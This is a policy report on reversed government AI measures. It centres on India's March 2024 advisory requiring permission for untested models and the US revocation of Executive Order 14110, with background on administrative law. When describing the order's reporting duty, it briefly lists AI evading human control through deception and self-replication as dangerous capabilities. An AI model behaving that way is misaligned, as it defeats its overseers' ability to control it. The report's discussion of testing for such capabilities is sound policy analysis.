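# Government AI guidance that was reversed or withdrawn, and what it means for frontier safety commitments

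## The instruments governments use for AI, and how each can be undone

Since 2023, several governments have issued instructions or guidance to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and some have since withdrawn them. India's electronics ministry told companies in March 2024 to get permission before releasing untested AI models, and dropped the requirement two weeks later. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Other governments announced AI laws that were never enacted.

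These reversals bear on AI safety because much of what governments expect from the developers of the most capable models is set out in similar instruments. For example, officials have used agreements and orders to ask companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. These are non-statutory instruments, meaning that no legislature passed them and no agency issued them as binding regulations under a law. The term covers advisories, executive orders, guidance notes and voluntary agreements.

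### The ladder of instruments

A government can take back some measures in an afternoon and others only after years. The difference lies mainly in how it made them. The Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, made this point before Trump's first term, in papers that are the subject of the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* Ranked roughly from the hardest to undo to the easiest, and following US practice where countries differ, the main instruments are these:

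| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What happens to those who ignore it | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone it covers, often including the government | Fines, court orders or prosecution | A later statute, or a court ruling |
| Regulation | An agency, under powers in a statute | The companies or people it covers | Penalties under the statute | A new rule-making, an act of the legislature, or a court ruling |
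| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies | Discipline inside government; companies feel the effects indirectly | A president's signature |
| Agency guidance | An agency | Usually no one outside the agency | No penalty for the breach itself, but perhaps closer scrutiny under the underlying law | A notice of withdrawal |
| Ministry advisory | A ministry | No one by its own force | The ministry may try to invoke an existing law | A new notice |
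| Voluntary agreement | A company and a government | The parties, by their word | Bad publicity and worse relations | Either side stops |

Regulations in the United States are durable because of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law on how agencies make decisions. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule that responds to the significant ones, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). An agency must generally repeat this process to repeal a rule, according to the program's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025).

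That protection has gaps, because an agency may skip public comment for "good cause", which covers cases where the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Rules on military and foreign affairs, grants and contracts are also exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking*. The foreign-affairs exemption matters for AI because governments use export controls to decide who can buy advanced chips. Congress can also cancel a rule by passing a joint resolution that the president signs. Members have introduced hundreds of these resolutions since 1996, and the GAO, Congress's audit office, counts 42 rules cancelled this way.

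An executive order is far easier to undo. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that an order has legal force only if it draws on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president. It stays in force when the president who signed it leaves office, but any successor can revoke it immediately without consulting anyone. For example, in April 1992 President George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009, each within weeks of succeeding a president of the other party.

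Congress can stop such a cycle by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia. The president must then follow the statute's procedure to lift them. Congress can also cancel an order or refuse to fund it, though a president who supports the order can veto the bill. By one count Richards cites, Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders.

Guidance is weaker still and lacks the force of law. *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) uses the term for statements in which an agency explains how it reads a law or plans to use its discretion. Agencies can issue these statements without the comment process. Critics object that agencies can, in practice, use guidance to bind companies without adequate accountability.

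Indian ministries use advisories in much the same way, to tell companies what they expect. The wording can suggest more legal force than an advisory has. The advisories of March 2024 warned of penalties under the Information Technology Act, but as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out, advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. A company that ignores one still risks a penalty if the ministry can establish a case under the Act itself.

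There is usually no such case to make under a voluntary agreement. Unless the parties have written a contract, a company that withdraws risks only its reputation and its access to officials, and a government that loses interest risks even less.

### Five ways a measure ends

These events leave companies in different positions, though news coverage tends to call them all reversals. A government rescinds an instrument by formally canceling it, as Trump did with Biden's order. It supersedes an instrument by replacing it, and narrows one by cutting what it covers or requires. An instrument lapses when its term ends without renewal, and a bill lapses when a parliamentary session closes before the vote. A government abandons a proposal or promise by dropping it before it takes effect.

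The labels can overlap. India's advisory of March 15, 2024 superseded the one of March 1 and also asked for less, dropping the requirement for permission. Between the two dates, a minister wrote on X that the first advisory applied only to large platforms and not to startups. The post seemed to narrow the advisory without changing its text, and IAPP records that the mismatch left people less sure whom the advisory covered. When more than one label fits, the formal act is the safer guide, because companies still have a text to follow when an instrument is superseded but may have none when it is rescinded.

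### What revocation leaves in place

When a government cancels an order, the actions officials have already taken because of it stay in place, and someone has to review them separately.

Revoking Biden's AI order did not undo everything that followed from it, so Trump had to address agencies' actions separately in a follow-up order. In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he told three senior advisers to review every policy, directive, regulation and order that agencies had adopted under Biden's order, and to identify those that conflicted with the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind these actions "consistent with applicable law", or propose doing so. Where a change would take time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. Two budget-office memoranda on AI in federal agencies had a separate 60-day deadline. According to Richards,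 Obama likewise revoked two Bush orders on rule-making in 2009 and, in the same document, told agencies to rescind the rules and guidelines that implemented them.

Revoking an executive order immediately ends any reporting duty that rests on the order alone. A regulation that an agency wrote in response to the order stays in force until the agency repeals it, and an office that a department set up keeps working until someone closes it.

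Withdrawing guidance can change even less. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, withdrew almost 70 guidance documents at once without asking for comments. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organization, advised lawyers that the underlying statutes and regulations had not changed and that the bureau could easily restore the documents later. An opinion piece, The Regulatory Review's *What Does the CFPB’s Mass Guidance Withdrawal Mean?* (2025), called the main effect rhetorical, because people who cite the old reasoning will now hear that the bureau withdrew it. Withdrawing AI guidance that explains an existing law should likewise leave the law in place. But much AI safety guidance has no law behind it, so nothing remains once the agency withdraws it.

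### Legal limits on changing course

US courts allow agencies to change their policies if they meet certain conditions. In the leading case, *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's 2004 decision that even one expletive in a broadcast could be indecent, after years of tolerating isolated ones. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position, that the statute permits the new policy and that there are good reasons for it. It does not have to persuade a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. It must explain itself more fully if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

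Reliance was central to *DHS v. Regents* (2020). In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security issued a memorandum that let certain people who had come to the country illegally as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. About 700,000 people enrolled. The department rescinded the memorandum in 2017, and all sides agreed that it had the power to do so. Chief Justice John Roberts, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, held the rescission unlawful, partly because the acting secretary had not considered how far people had built their lives around the program. The government argued that the memorandum expressly conferred no rights. Roberts answered that this disclaimer might weaken a claim of reliance, but the agency still had to weigh the claim before deciding, and could then rescind anyway. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that one memorandum had created the program, so another should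 be enough to end it, and warned that the ruling would let outgoing administrations constrain their successors.

*Regents* gives defenders of AI guidance some help, because it shows that people can rely even on a document that disclaims legal force. Such reliance can win them a better explanation and some delay. The Court has since been reluctant to credit reliance. In 2025 it unanimously rejected most of a complaint by two e-cigarette companies that the Food and Drug Administration had told them one thing in guidance and done another, as Howe reported in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*. Justice Samuel Alito added, in a line quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance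 interest. An AI developer that had planned around lenient guidance would probably fare no better.

How fully an agency must explain a withdrawal is still open to dispute. When the consumer bureau withdrew its guidance, its acting head said the benefits outweighed the cost to any "purported reliance interests", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB rescinds 67 guidance documents* (2025). The writer in The Regulatory Review thought the withdrawal probably broke the APA.

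The president has none of these duties, and so can cancel an AI order without taking comments, giving good reasons or considering who relied on it. The exemption comes from *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), in which Massachusetts sued because the way officials counted overseas military personnel after the 1990 census had moved one of its House seats to Washington State. The Supreme Court held that courts cannot review the president's actions under the APA. Congress had not named the president in the Act, and out of respect for the separation of powers the Court would not read that silence as including him. *Constraining the Statutory President* (Kovacs 2020) stresses that the exemption holds even when the president's power comes purely from a statute. Courts can still review whether an order violates a statute or the Constitution.

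Courts disagree about whether an agency acting on a president's instructions must consider alternatives to them, as the *Harvard Law Review* explained in its 2025 comment on *Nebraska v. Su*. Biden had ordered a $15 minimum wage for federal contractors, and the Labor Department wrote the rule. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit faulted the department for failing to consider alternatives to Biden's figure. The D.C. Circuit had earlier held, in a case about research funding, that an agency need not consider alternatives to a presidential directive. If the D.C. Circuit's view prevails, a president could shield an agency's reversal from much of the usual scrutiny by ordering it. Trump went further in April 2025, when he ordered the repeal of a rule on showerheads and declared public comment unnecessary "because I am ordering the repeal".

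Under the British doctrine of legitimate expectation, if a public body has made a clear and unqualified promise, a court may require it to consult before breaking the promise or, occasionally, to keep it. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its assurance that a severely disabled woman could stay in a particular care home for life. The authority had made that promise to only a few people, and courts are much more reluctant to enforce promises about national policy. In 2008 the High Court refused to enforce an alleged government promise of a referendum on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, treating the choice as political. Courts would likewise refuse to hold ministers to a promised AI bill.

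In India, a government advisory can bind companies only so far as it restates or validly applies a duty that already exists under a statute. The executive cannot restrict people's rights without a law that authorizes it, and in *Kharak Singh v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1962) the Supreme Court held that police instructions with no statutory basis did not count as law.

### Why frontier safety commitments sit on the lower rungs

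A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A frontier safety commitment is a developer's promise, made on its own or to a government, to test, secure, report on or hold back such models. Many of these promises involve pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities before the public can use it. Two government bodies do much of the official testing. UK AISI began in 2023 as Britain's AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

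The European Union and some US states have put some frontier safety commitments into law, but most remain promises, probably mainly because promises were faster to obtain. In 2023 neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament had a bill on frontier models that was close to passing, whereas a government could collect company signatures in weeks. The science of testing was also young, and officials did not yet know what to require. A developer can rewrite its own policy much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which suited companies and, to a degree, those officials. The testing bodies started without any statutory power to demand access to a model, so they depended on developers' consent.

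A developer's promise to a government can fail if the developer weakens its policy, or if the government closes the office that receives the reports or stops asking for them.

### Which cases, and what they cannot show

The following cases are AI measures that national governments issued or publicly promised in 2023 or later, then rescinded, superseded, narrowed, abandoned or let lapse. Each left enough of a public record to compare what the government first asked for with what remained. For comparison, the report also includes stronger instruments, namely laws in the European Union and US states, and some weaker ones that survived a change of government.

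These cases cannot show how often governments reverse themselves on AI, because the main ones were chosen for having a reversal. Instruments that stay in force are also harder to find, since reversals make news and an advisory that lasts for years rarely does. A reliable estimate would need a full list of the AI instruments that governments have issued since 2023 and what happened to each.

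## India: the March 2024 advisory requiring permission for untested models

In March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) briefly required permission for untested AI models, basing the requirement on a law about websites that carry other people's posts. Applying that law to chatbots caused much of the confusion that followed.

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) protects "intermediaries" from liability for what their users post. Intermediaries are companies that store or transmit content for others, such as social networks, search engines and web hosts. A company can lose this protection, known as safe harbor, if it fails to exercise due diligence. The ministry's 2021 rules under the Act (the IT Rules) list the due diligence duties. Under Rule 3(1)(b), for example, companies must make reasonable efforts to keep misinformation,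 impersonation and threats to state security off their services.

### Deepfakes, Gemini and an election

MeitY had been using this condition for several months to press companies about deepfakes. In November 2023, days after a fake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread online, the ministry set large social media companies a deadline for taking down reported deepfakes. *Three Justifications—and the AI Accelerant—of India's Digital Censorship Infrastructure* (Gupta, 2026) gives the deadline as 36 hours, while *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) gives it as 24.

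In December the ministry issued another advisory, which told all intermediaries to explain clearly to users what the rules prohibit. A note by the law firm JSA, *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), dates it December 23. The later date of December 26 is almost certainly right, because the ministry's own letter of March 1 uses it and Zee Business' *Deepfake concerns* describes an official release from that day.

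Then Google's AI model, Gemini, was asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and said he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", The Wire reported. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, publicly called the answer a direct violation of the intermediary rules and of criminal law, according to Sinha. A general election was also due to begin in April, and IAPP describes the advisories as part of a government effort against misinformation before the vote.

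News reports at the time, including one in Udayavani, presented the March 1 advisory as a response to the Gemini dispute. The advisory does not mention Gemini and instead cites companies' failures in due diligence. But the timing and the minister's anger make the link likely, and the text includes a clause on bias and elections that fits both events.

### What the ministry demanded on March 1

MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms* (2024) told companies to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms to users on the "Indian Internet". Companies also had to label the output as possibly wrong before release. Sandip Chatterjee, a scientist who coordinated the ministry's cyber-law group, signed the two-page letter. It "advised" companies to take these steps, said that they "must" have permission, and then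 "requested" them to comply immediately. They had 15 days to report what they had done.

It was hard to see how anyone could comply. The lawyer Tripathy (2024) pointed out in *Analysis* that the ministry had not explained how to apply for permission or what information to provide. India also had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognized laboratory that could establish when a model had been tested enough. The term "unreliable" was also unclear. IPRMENTLAW (2024), a legal news site, observed that no AI company could guarantee fully reliable output, so the term seemed to cover every AI product on the market.

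The clause had little to do with pre-release testing, though it looks like an early form of licensing for frontier models. The ministry's stated concerns were unlawful content, bias, elections and deepfakes. It did not ask for test results or name any dangerous capability, so a company could in principle have obtained permission without showing that anyone had tested the model.

### The reaction, and three explanations in one day

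The demand surprised the industry. In April 2023 the government had told parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI (Carnegie India, 2024), although MeitY was also circulating plans for a Digital India Act that would cover high-risk AI systems.

Start-ups objected most loudly. Several complained that the advisory "kills startups trying to build something in the field" (quoted in Sinha), because only very large companies could afford the extra testing and the approval process. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) reports that foreign technology companies also questioned its purpose and whether it could work.

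On March 4 the government offered three explanations. Chandrasekhar said in a post on X that start-ups were exempt. In a second post he described permission as a kind of insurance. He argued that companies already faced criminal liability and the loss of safe harbor if an under-tested model caused harm or enabled unlawful content, and that they could protect themselves by asking the government first. His senior colleague, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the advisory was not binding and was meant for significant social media intermediaries, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). The IT Rules define these as social media companies with at least five million registered users in India.

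MeitY never wrote the exemption for start-ups into either advisory, so a start-up that trusted the post would have had little to rely on in court. Sinha challenged the insurance argument by asking which law let the government protect a company that was otherwise breaking the law, and why start-ups should be denied that protection if it was real.

### What changed on March 15

The ministry replaced the advisory on March 15, one day before the companies' reports were due. The new text dropped two demands and kept nearly everything else.

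| Subject | March 1 text | March 15 text |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Explicit government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable models | No permission needed |
| Labels on such models | Label the output as possibly unreliable | Same, now also for foundation models and further development of them |
| Consent pop-up | Optional way to warn users | Optional; an equivalent method will do |
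| Unlawful content | Do not let users share content that breaks Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | Same, plus any other law in force |
| Bias and elections | Do not permit bias, discrimination or threats to the electoral process | Same |
| Notice to users | Warn users what happens if they deal in unlawful content | Same |
| Synthetic media | Label possible deepfakes and misinformation, or embed permanent metadata that can identify their source | Same, and the metadata must also identify whoever alters the content |
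| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | No report needed |
| Penalties | Possible prosecution under the IT Act and other criminal laws | Same |
| Deadline | Immediate | Immediate |

The second text went further than the first letter by referring to all other laws and requiring that later edits be traceable. Some commentators thought it was also harsher in other places. IAPP, for example, says it expanded the consequences of non-compliance to include prosecution under criminal laws such as the Indian Penal Code. That overstates the change, because the first letter had already threatened prosecution under the IT Act and other criminal statutes.

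The metadata clause was probably the most demanding one left. Companies would have to mark content as artificial and also identify the people who made or altered it. Tripathy expected this to be slow and expensive, and noted that WhatsApp and others had struggled to trace messages. The ban on bias was also hard to satisfy. Many Indian languages assign a gender to nouns, so a method for finding gender bias in English may not work in them, and some biases appear only once people use a model in a particular setting.

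Lawyers writing at the time attributed the change to industry concerns, public debate or the ambiguity of the first text. These explanations are compatible, but AZB & Partners qualified theirs with "presumably". The evidence that industry pressure caused the withdrawal is mostly that the ministry acted after founders objected and that it removed the clause they had attacked.

The second text also left unclear whom it covered. Mondaq's *AI in the spotlight* names eight services and companies that reportedly received it, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the Indian company ShareChat. But the text addressed all intermediaries and "platforms", and neither the Act nor the rules define "platform". Tripathy advised every intermediary to follow it until the ministry formally said otherwise.

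### Whether the ministry had the power

MeitY cited the IT Act and the IT Rules in the advisory's subject line and Rule 3(1)(b) in the text. Section 87 of the Act allows the government to make rules for intermediaries. But no provision MeitY cited lets it decide which AI models may go on sale. Tripathy called the permission clause arguably an overreach because it set up a licensing system that the Act did not authorize.

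The government's best answer is that it was only explaining due diligence. On this view, a company was free to ignore the advisory, but a court might later treat that as evidence of carelessness and deny the company safe harbor. Tripathy accepted this reasoning for the March 15 text, most of which elaborates on Rule 3. The reasoning can justify a warning to users about unlawful posts, but not a permission requirement, because nothing in Rule 3 resembles a duty to get a product approved.

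All these duties fall on intermediaries, and the government has still not settled whether a company whose chatbot writes its own answers is one. Tripathy assumed that ChatGPT counted. In July 2026 the government told parliament only that the answer depends on what a service does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). A developer that sells its model to other companies and has no users of its own fits the definition even less well, though its customers might pass the duties on to it by contract.

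The ministry withdrew the permission clause before a court could rule on it. The IT Rules of 2021, on which the clause was based, were also in doubt, with 17 petitions then pending against them by Sinha's count.

### A nimble state, or a lasting demand for control

Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, saw the withdrawal as evidence of a nimble government. He argued that India wanted the economic benefits of AI and preferred to respond to problems as they arose instead of regulating early. After March 15, companies were again responsible for balancing innovation and risk. He expected large developers to bring more untested models into India as a result, which he thought would speed up adoption. He also expected the government to keep "the hammer" nearby in case AI tools fueled misinformation.

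Gupta is much less forgiving. He founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, and represents clients in several of the challenges to the IT Rules, so he is a party to the dispute. He writes about all the ministry's deepfake measures since 2023 and does not single out the March advisories. In his account, the government starts from a real harm, such as fake intimate images or fraud, writes broad powers to deal with it, and then uses them against satire, journalism and opposition politicians. The clauses the ministry kept on March 15 fit this description well. The advisory does not define "bias" or "threaten the integrity of the electoral process", and a company worried about its safe harbor has good reason to interpret them broadly.

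Gupta also cites figures showing that the ministry's orders to block online content rose from about 6,000 a year before late 2023 to roughly 12,600 in 2024 and 24,300 in 2025. These figures support his view that official control over speech has grown, but they are weak evidence about the advisories' effect because the ministry has a separate legal power to block content.

Both readings are partly right. The ministry corrected a bad clause quickly and has not restored the permission requirement. But it had to correct the clause partly because an advisory needs no consultation, so nobody outside government could point out the problems first. Gupta's account more accurately describes what happened to the other clauses.

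### The 2025 guidelines

On November 5, 2025, MeitY published the India AI Governance Guidelines, written by a committee led by Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The government had released an earlier draft for public comment. At the launch, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

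One of the guidelines' seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", is that responsible innovation should come before caution, other things being equal. This is nearly the opposite of the March 1 clause, which would have held products back until an official approved them. Instead of requiring permission, the committee recommended voluntary measures, a national database of AI incidents, and more resources for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which would develop standards and testing methods. It left new laws for emerging risks to the long term.

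In December 2025 the government told parliament that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), which records that statement, also says that the guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies with statutory powers, and that India needs no general AI law at this stage. Any restriction must therefore come from existing laws on data, online content and particular industries, and none of the laws the statement names was written to control the release of a dangerous general-purpose model. The official summary, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), acknowledges that current voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability".

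### Labels become law

The demand to label synthetic media later became part of the IT Rules. MeitY's October 2025 draft required the label to cover at least 10 percent of an image's surface or play during the first 10 percent of an audio clip. The ministry cut this requirement from the final rules, which require only that companies label such content "clearly and prominently", according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*. It also narrowed the definition of synthetic content, and a senior official said there would be exceptions for the automatic improvements that phone cameras make (LawChakra, 2026).

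MeitY issued the final rules on February 10, 2026, and they took effect ten days later, making large parts of the March 2024 advisory binding. Companies must label AI-generated content, attach metadata that shows its origin, and warn users, or they can lose safe harbor. Social media companies must also get users to disclose when a post is AI-generated. The rules also cut the time for removing certain unlawful content from 36 hours to three, which Gupta says leaves no room for context or appeal.

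In March 2026 the ministry published a draft, MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), that would make compliance with its advisories part of due diligence under section 79. Until then, a company could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without a clearly defined legal penalty, as ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explained. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) objected that companies would have to obey a wide range of executive instructions to keep their section 79 protection. In April the ministry also proposed that labels stay on screen for the full length of AI-generated video.

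The permission clause might have failed even under the draft, which requires an advisory to identify its legal basis and be consistent with the Act and the rules. The March 1 letter identified no legal basis for requiring permission. The clauses on unlawful content would meet these requirements more easily because they restate Rule 3(1)(b).

In August 2026 an official said the ministry might bring this provision into force separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry does not appear to have done so by early December, but it has continued to issue advisories. One in October dealt with misleading posts during protests. Another, which Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on December 2, called on platforms to share government takedown notices with the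 users affected.

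## United States: the 2023 executive order on AI and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI on October 30, 2023, four months before India's advisory. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The order assigned tasks to most of the federal government, and much of that work outlasted it, but the duty it placed on developers of the most capable models ended with the revocation.

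### What Biden ordered

Most of the order was a list of tasks for federal agencies, many of them due within 90 to 270 days. The tasks in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) followed eight principles, including safety, competition, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers look for harmful behavior in a model. The Energy Department had to develop ways to check whether models could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

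By the end of 2024, the Biden administration reported that agencies had met their goals, except for a few due in 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025).

### The duty to report on frontier models

Section 4.2 of the order told the Commerce Department to require continuing reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly what people now call a frontier model. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that was good, or could easily become good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through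 deception. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so Biden also set a provisional threshold based on computing power. Companies had to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models that learned mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second, a speed at which it would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

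Developers had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from attackers. They had to say who held the model's weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to copy it, and how they secured those weights. They also had to share red-team test results. Until NIST wrote its guidelines, that meant results from any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's potential to self-replicate.

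The reporting requirement in Section 4.2 was much lighter than a license. It gave Commerce no power to stop a release, and Biden did not ask companies to get permission, although India's ministry later did. A company could release a model with worrying test results as long as it reported them.

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry to support national defense. One provision allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including to study what American industry can supply. President Barack Obama had delegated DPA powers to the Commerce Department in a 2012 order, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used them to survey industries. BIS sent AI companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline.

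A separate part of section 4.2 would require American cloud companies to tell Commerce when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden based this requirement on emergency powers against malicious cyber activity rather than on the DPA.

### The rule that would have made reporting routine

In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would replace the one-time survey with quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). A company that planned to start a training run above 10^26 operations within six months, or to acquire a large enough cluster, would email BIS by the next quarterly date. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to clarify anything BIS found unclear. A company that had stopped such work would still have to confirm each quarter,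 for seven quarters, that it had nothing to report.

BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, all of them large, and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if all 15 reported. BIS also noted that the threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, so the first reports would mostly have concerned models still in preparation. But BIS reserved the right to ask about more than the order required, because its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics.

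To fit the DPA, BIS had to present AI safety as a question of defense supply. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing them and whether they were reliable and secure. This argument is convincing for a model that helps fly a drone but less so for a test of whether a chatbot can help an amateur make a pathogen, though the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security.

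The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, less than a month before the presidential election. BIS had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

### The campaign against the order

Trump promised to cancel the order at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in late 2023. He presented it as a free-speech issue and also promised to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. But the order did not cover how social media companies moderate posts, apart from encouraging watermarks and standards for AI-generated content, according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024).

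The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise and added an economic reason. It called the order "dangerous", said that it "hinders AI Innovation" and objected to its "Radical Leftwing ideas". The party offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" in its place. The party's national committee did not tell Defense One why it wanted to repeal this order in particular.

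Some technology companies also worked against the order. Defense One cited reports in Politico and The Washington Post that companies and Republicans wanted to stop the government from using the DPA for AI, and that people in Silicon Valley hoped Trump would undo Biden's rules. These reports show that industry applied pressure, but not how much it influenced Trump.

### Two orders in one week

Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order is 59th on the list, between one about COVID-19 vaccination requirements and one about sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

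Trump gave the revoking order's number as 14148 in his notice to Congress, reproduced in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), though some law-firm summaries give a different number. In the notice, he cited the national emergency laws, which Biden had used for the part of the 2023 order about foreign cloud customers, and said that the underlying emergency over cyberattacks "remains in effect". A later president could therefore use that emergency again for similar rules.

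The White House gave its reasons three days later, with Order 14179. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), said that Trump was "fulfilling his promise" to revoke an order that imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI", and that Biden's requirements would "stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership". The fact sheet reused the platform's words "dangerous" and "hinders AI innovation", and ended with the platform's phrase about free speech and human flourishing. Order 14179 also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, connected this language to the campaign and to Elon Musk, then a Trump adviser, who had warned about "woke AI".

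Neither document named the requirements that burdened companies. The reporting duty is the most likely candidate, because it was the order's main requirement for AI developers.

Order 14179 also began the review of agencies' earlier actions and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. Eric Gastfriend, who directed the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told O'Brien and Parvini that agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies before Order 14179, as soon as Trump revoked the 2023 order.

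### The arguments over revocation

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, raised a serious legal objection to the order. It argued that the DPA is meant to boost production, build stockpiles and give the government priority in buying physical goods, and that collecting information about AI models is unrelated to those aims. BIS had a good answer, because the Act expressly allows the president to demand information for studies of industry. But that answer works better for an occasional survey than for permanent quarterly reports with open-ended questions. No court had settled the question when Trump revoked the order.

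Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, said in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that Biden's White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". He also told Defense One that the order had politicized AI and "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". How easily Trump revoked the order supports the first point. The second is harder to judge, because Congress had no bill on frontier models close to passing in 2023.

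Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to computing thresholds on technical grounds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group. A threshold is easy to check before training begins, but it measures the size of a project rather than the danger of the result. An efficient developer could build a dangerous model below the threshold, and a harmless model above it would still trigger the reports.

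The claim that the order was a heavy burden is less convincing. Even if BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours was several times too low, the cost would have been trivial for companies that could afford such training runs. The risk to secrecy was a stronger objection. BIS itself described the information as "extremely sensitive", and a leak or theft could have hurt a developer far more than the paperwork.

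As for left-wing ideas, the order did include "equity and civil rights" among its eight principles, and Biden linked it to an earlier order on racial equity. A president who opposed those policies had reason to rewrite the parts based on them, but the reporting duty contained nothing about equity.

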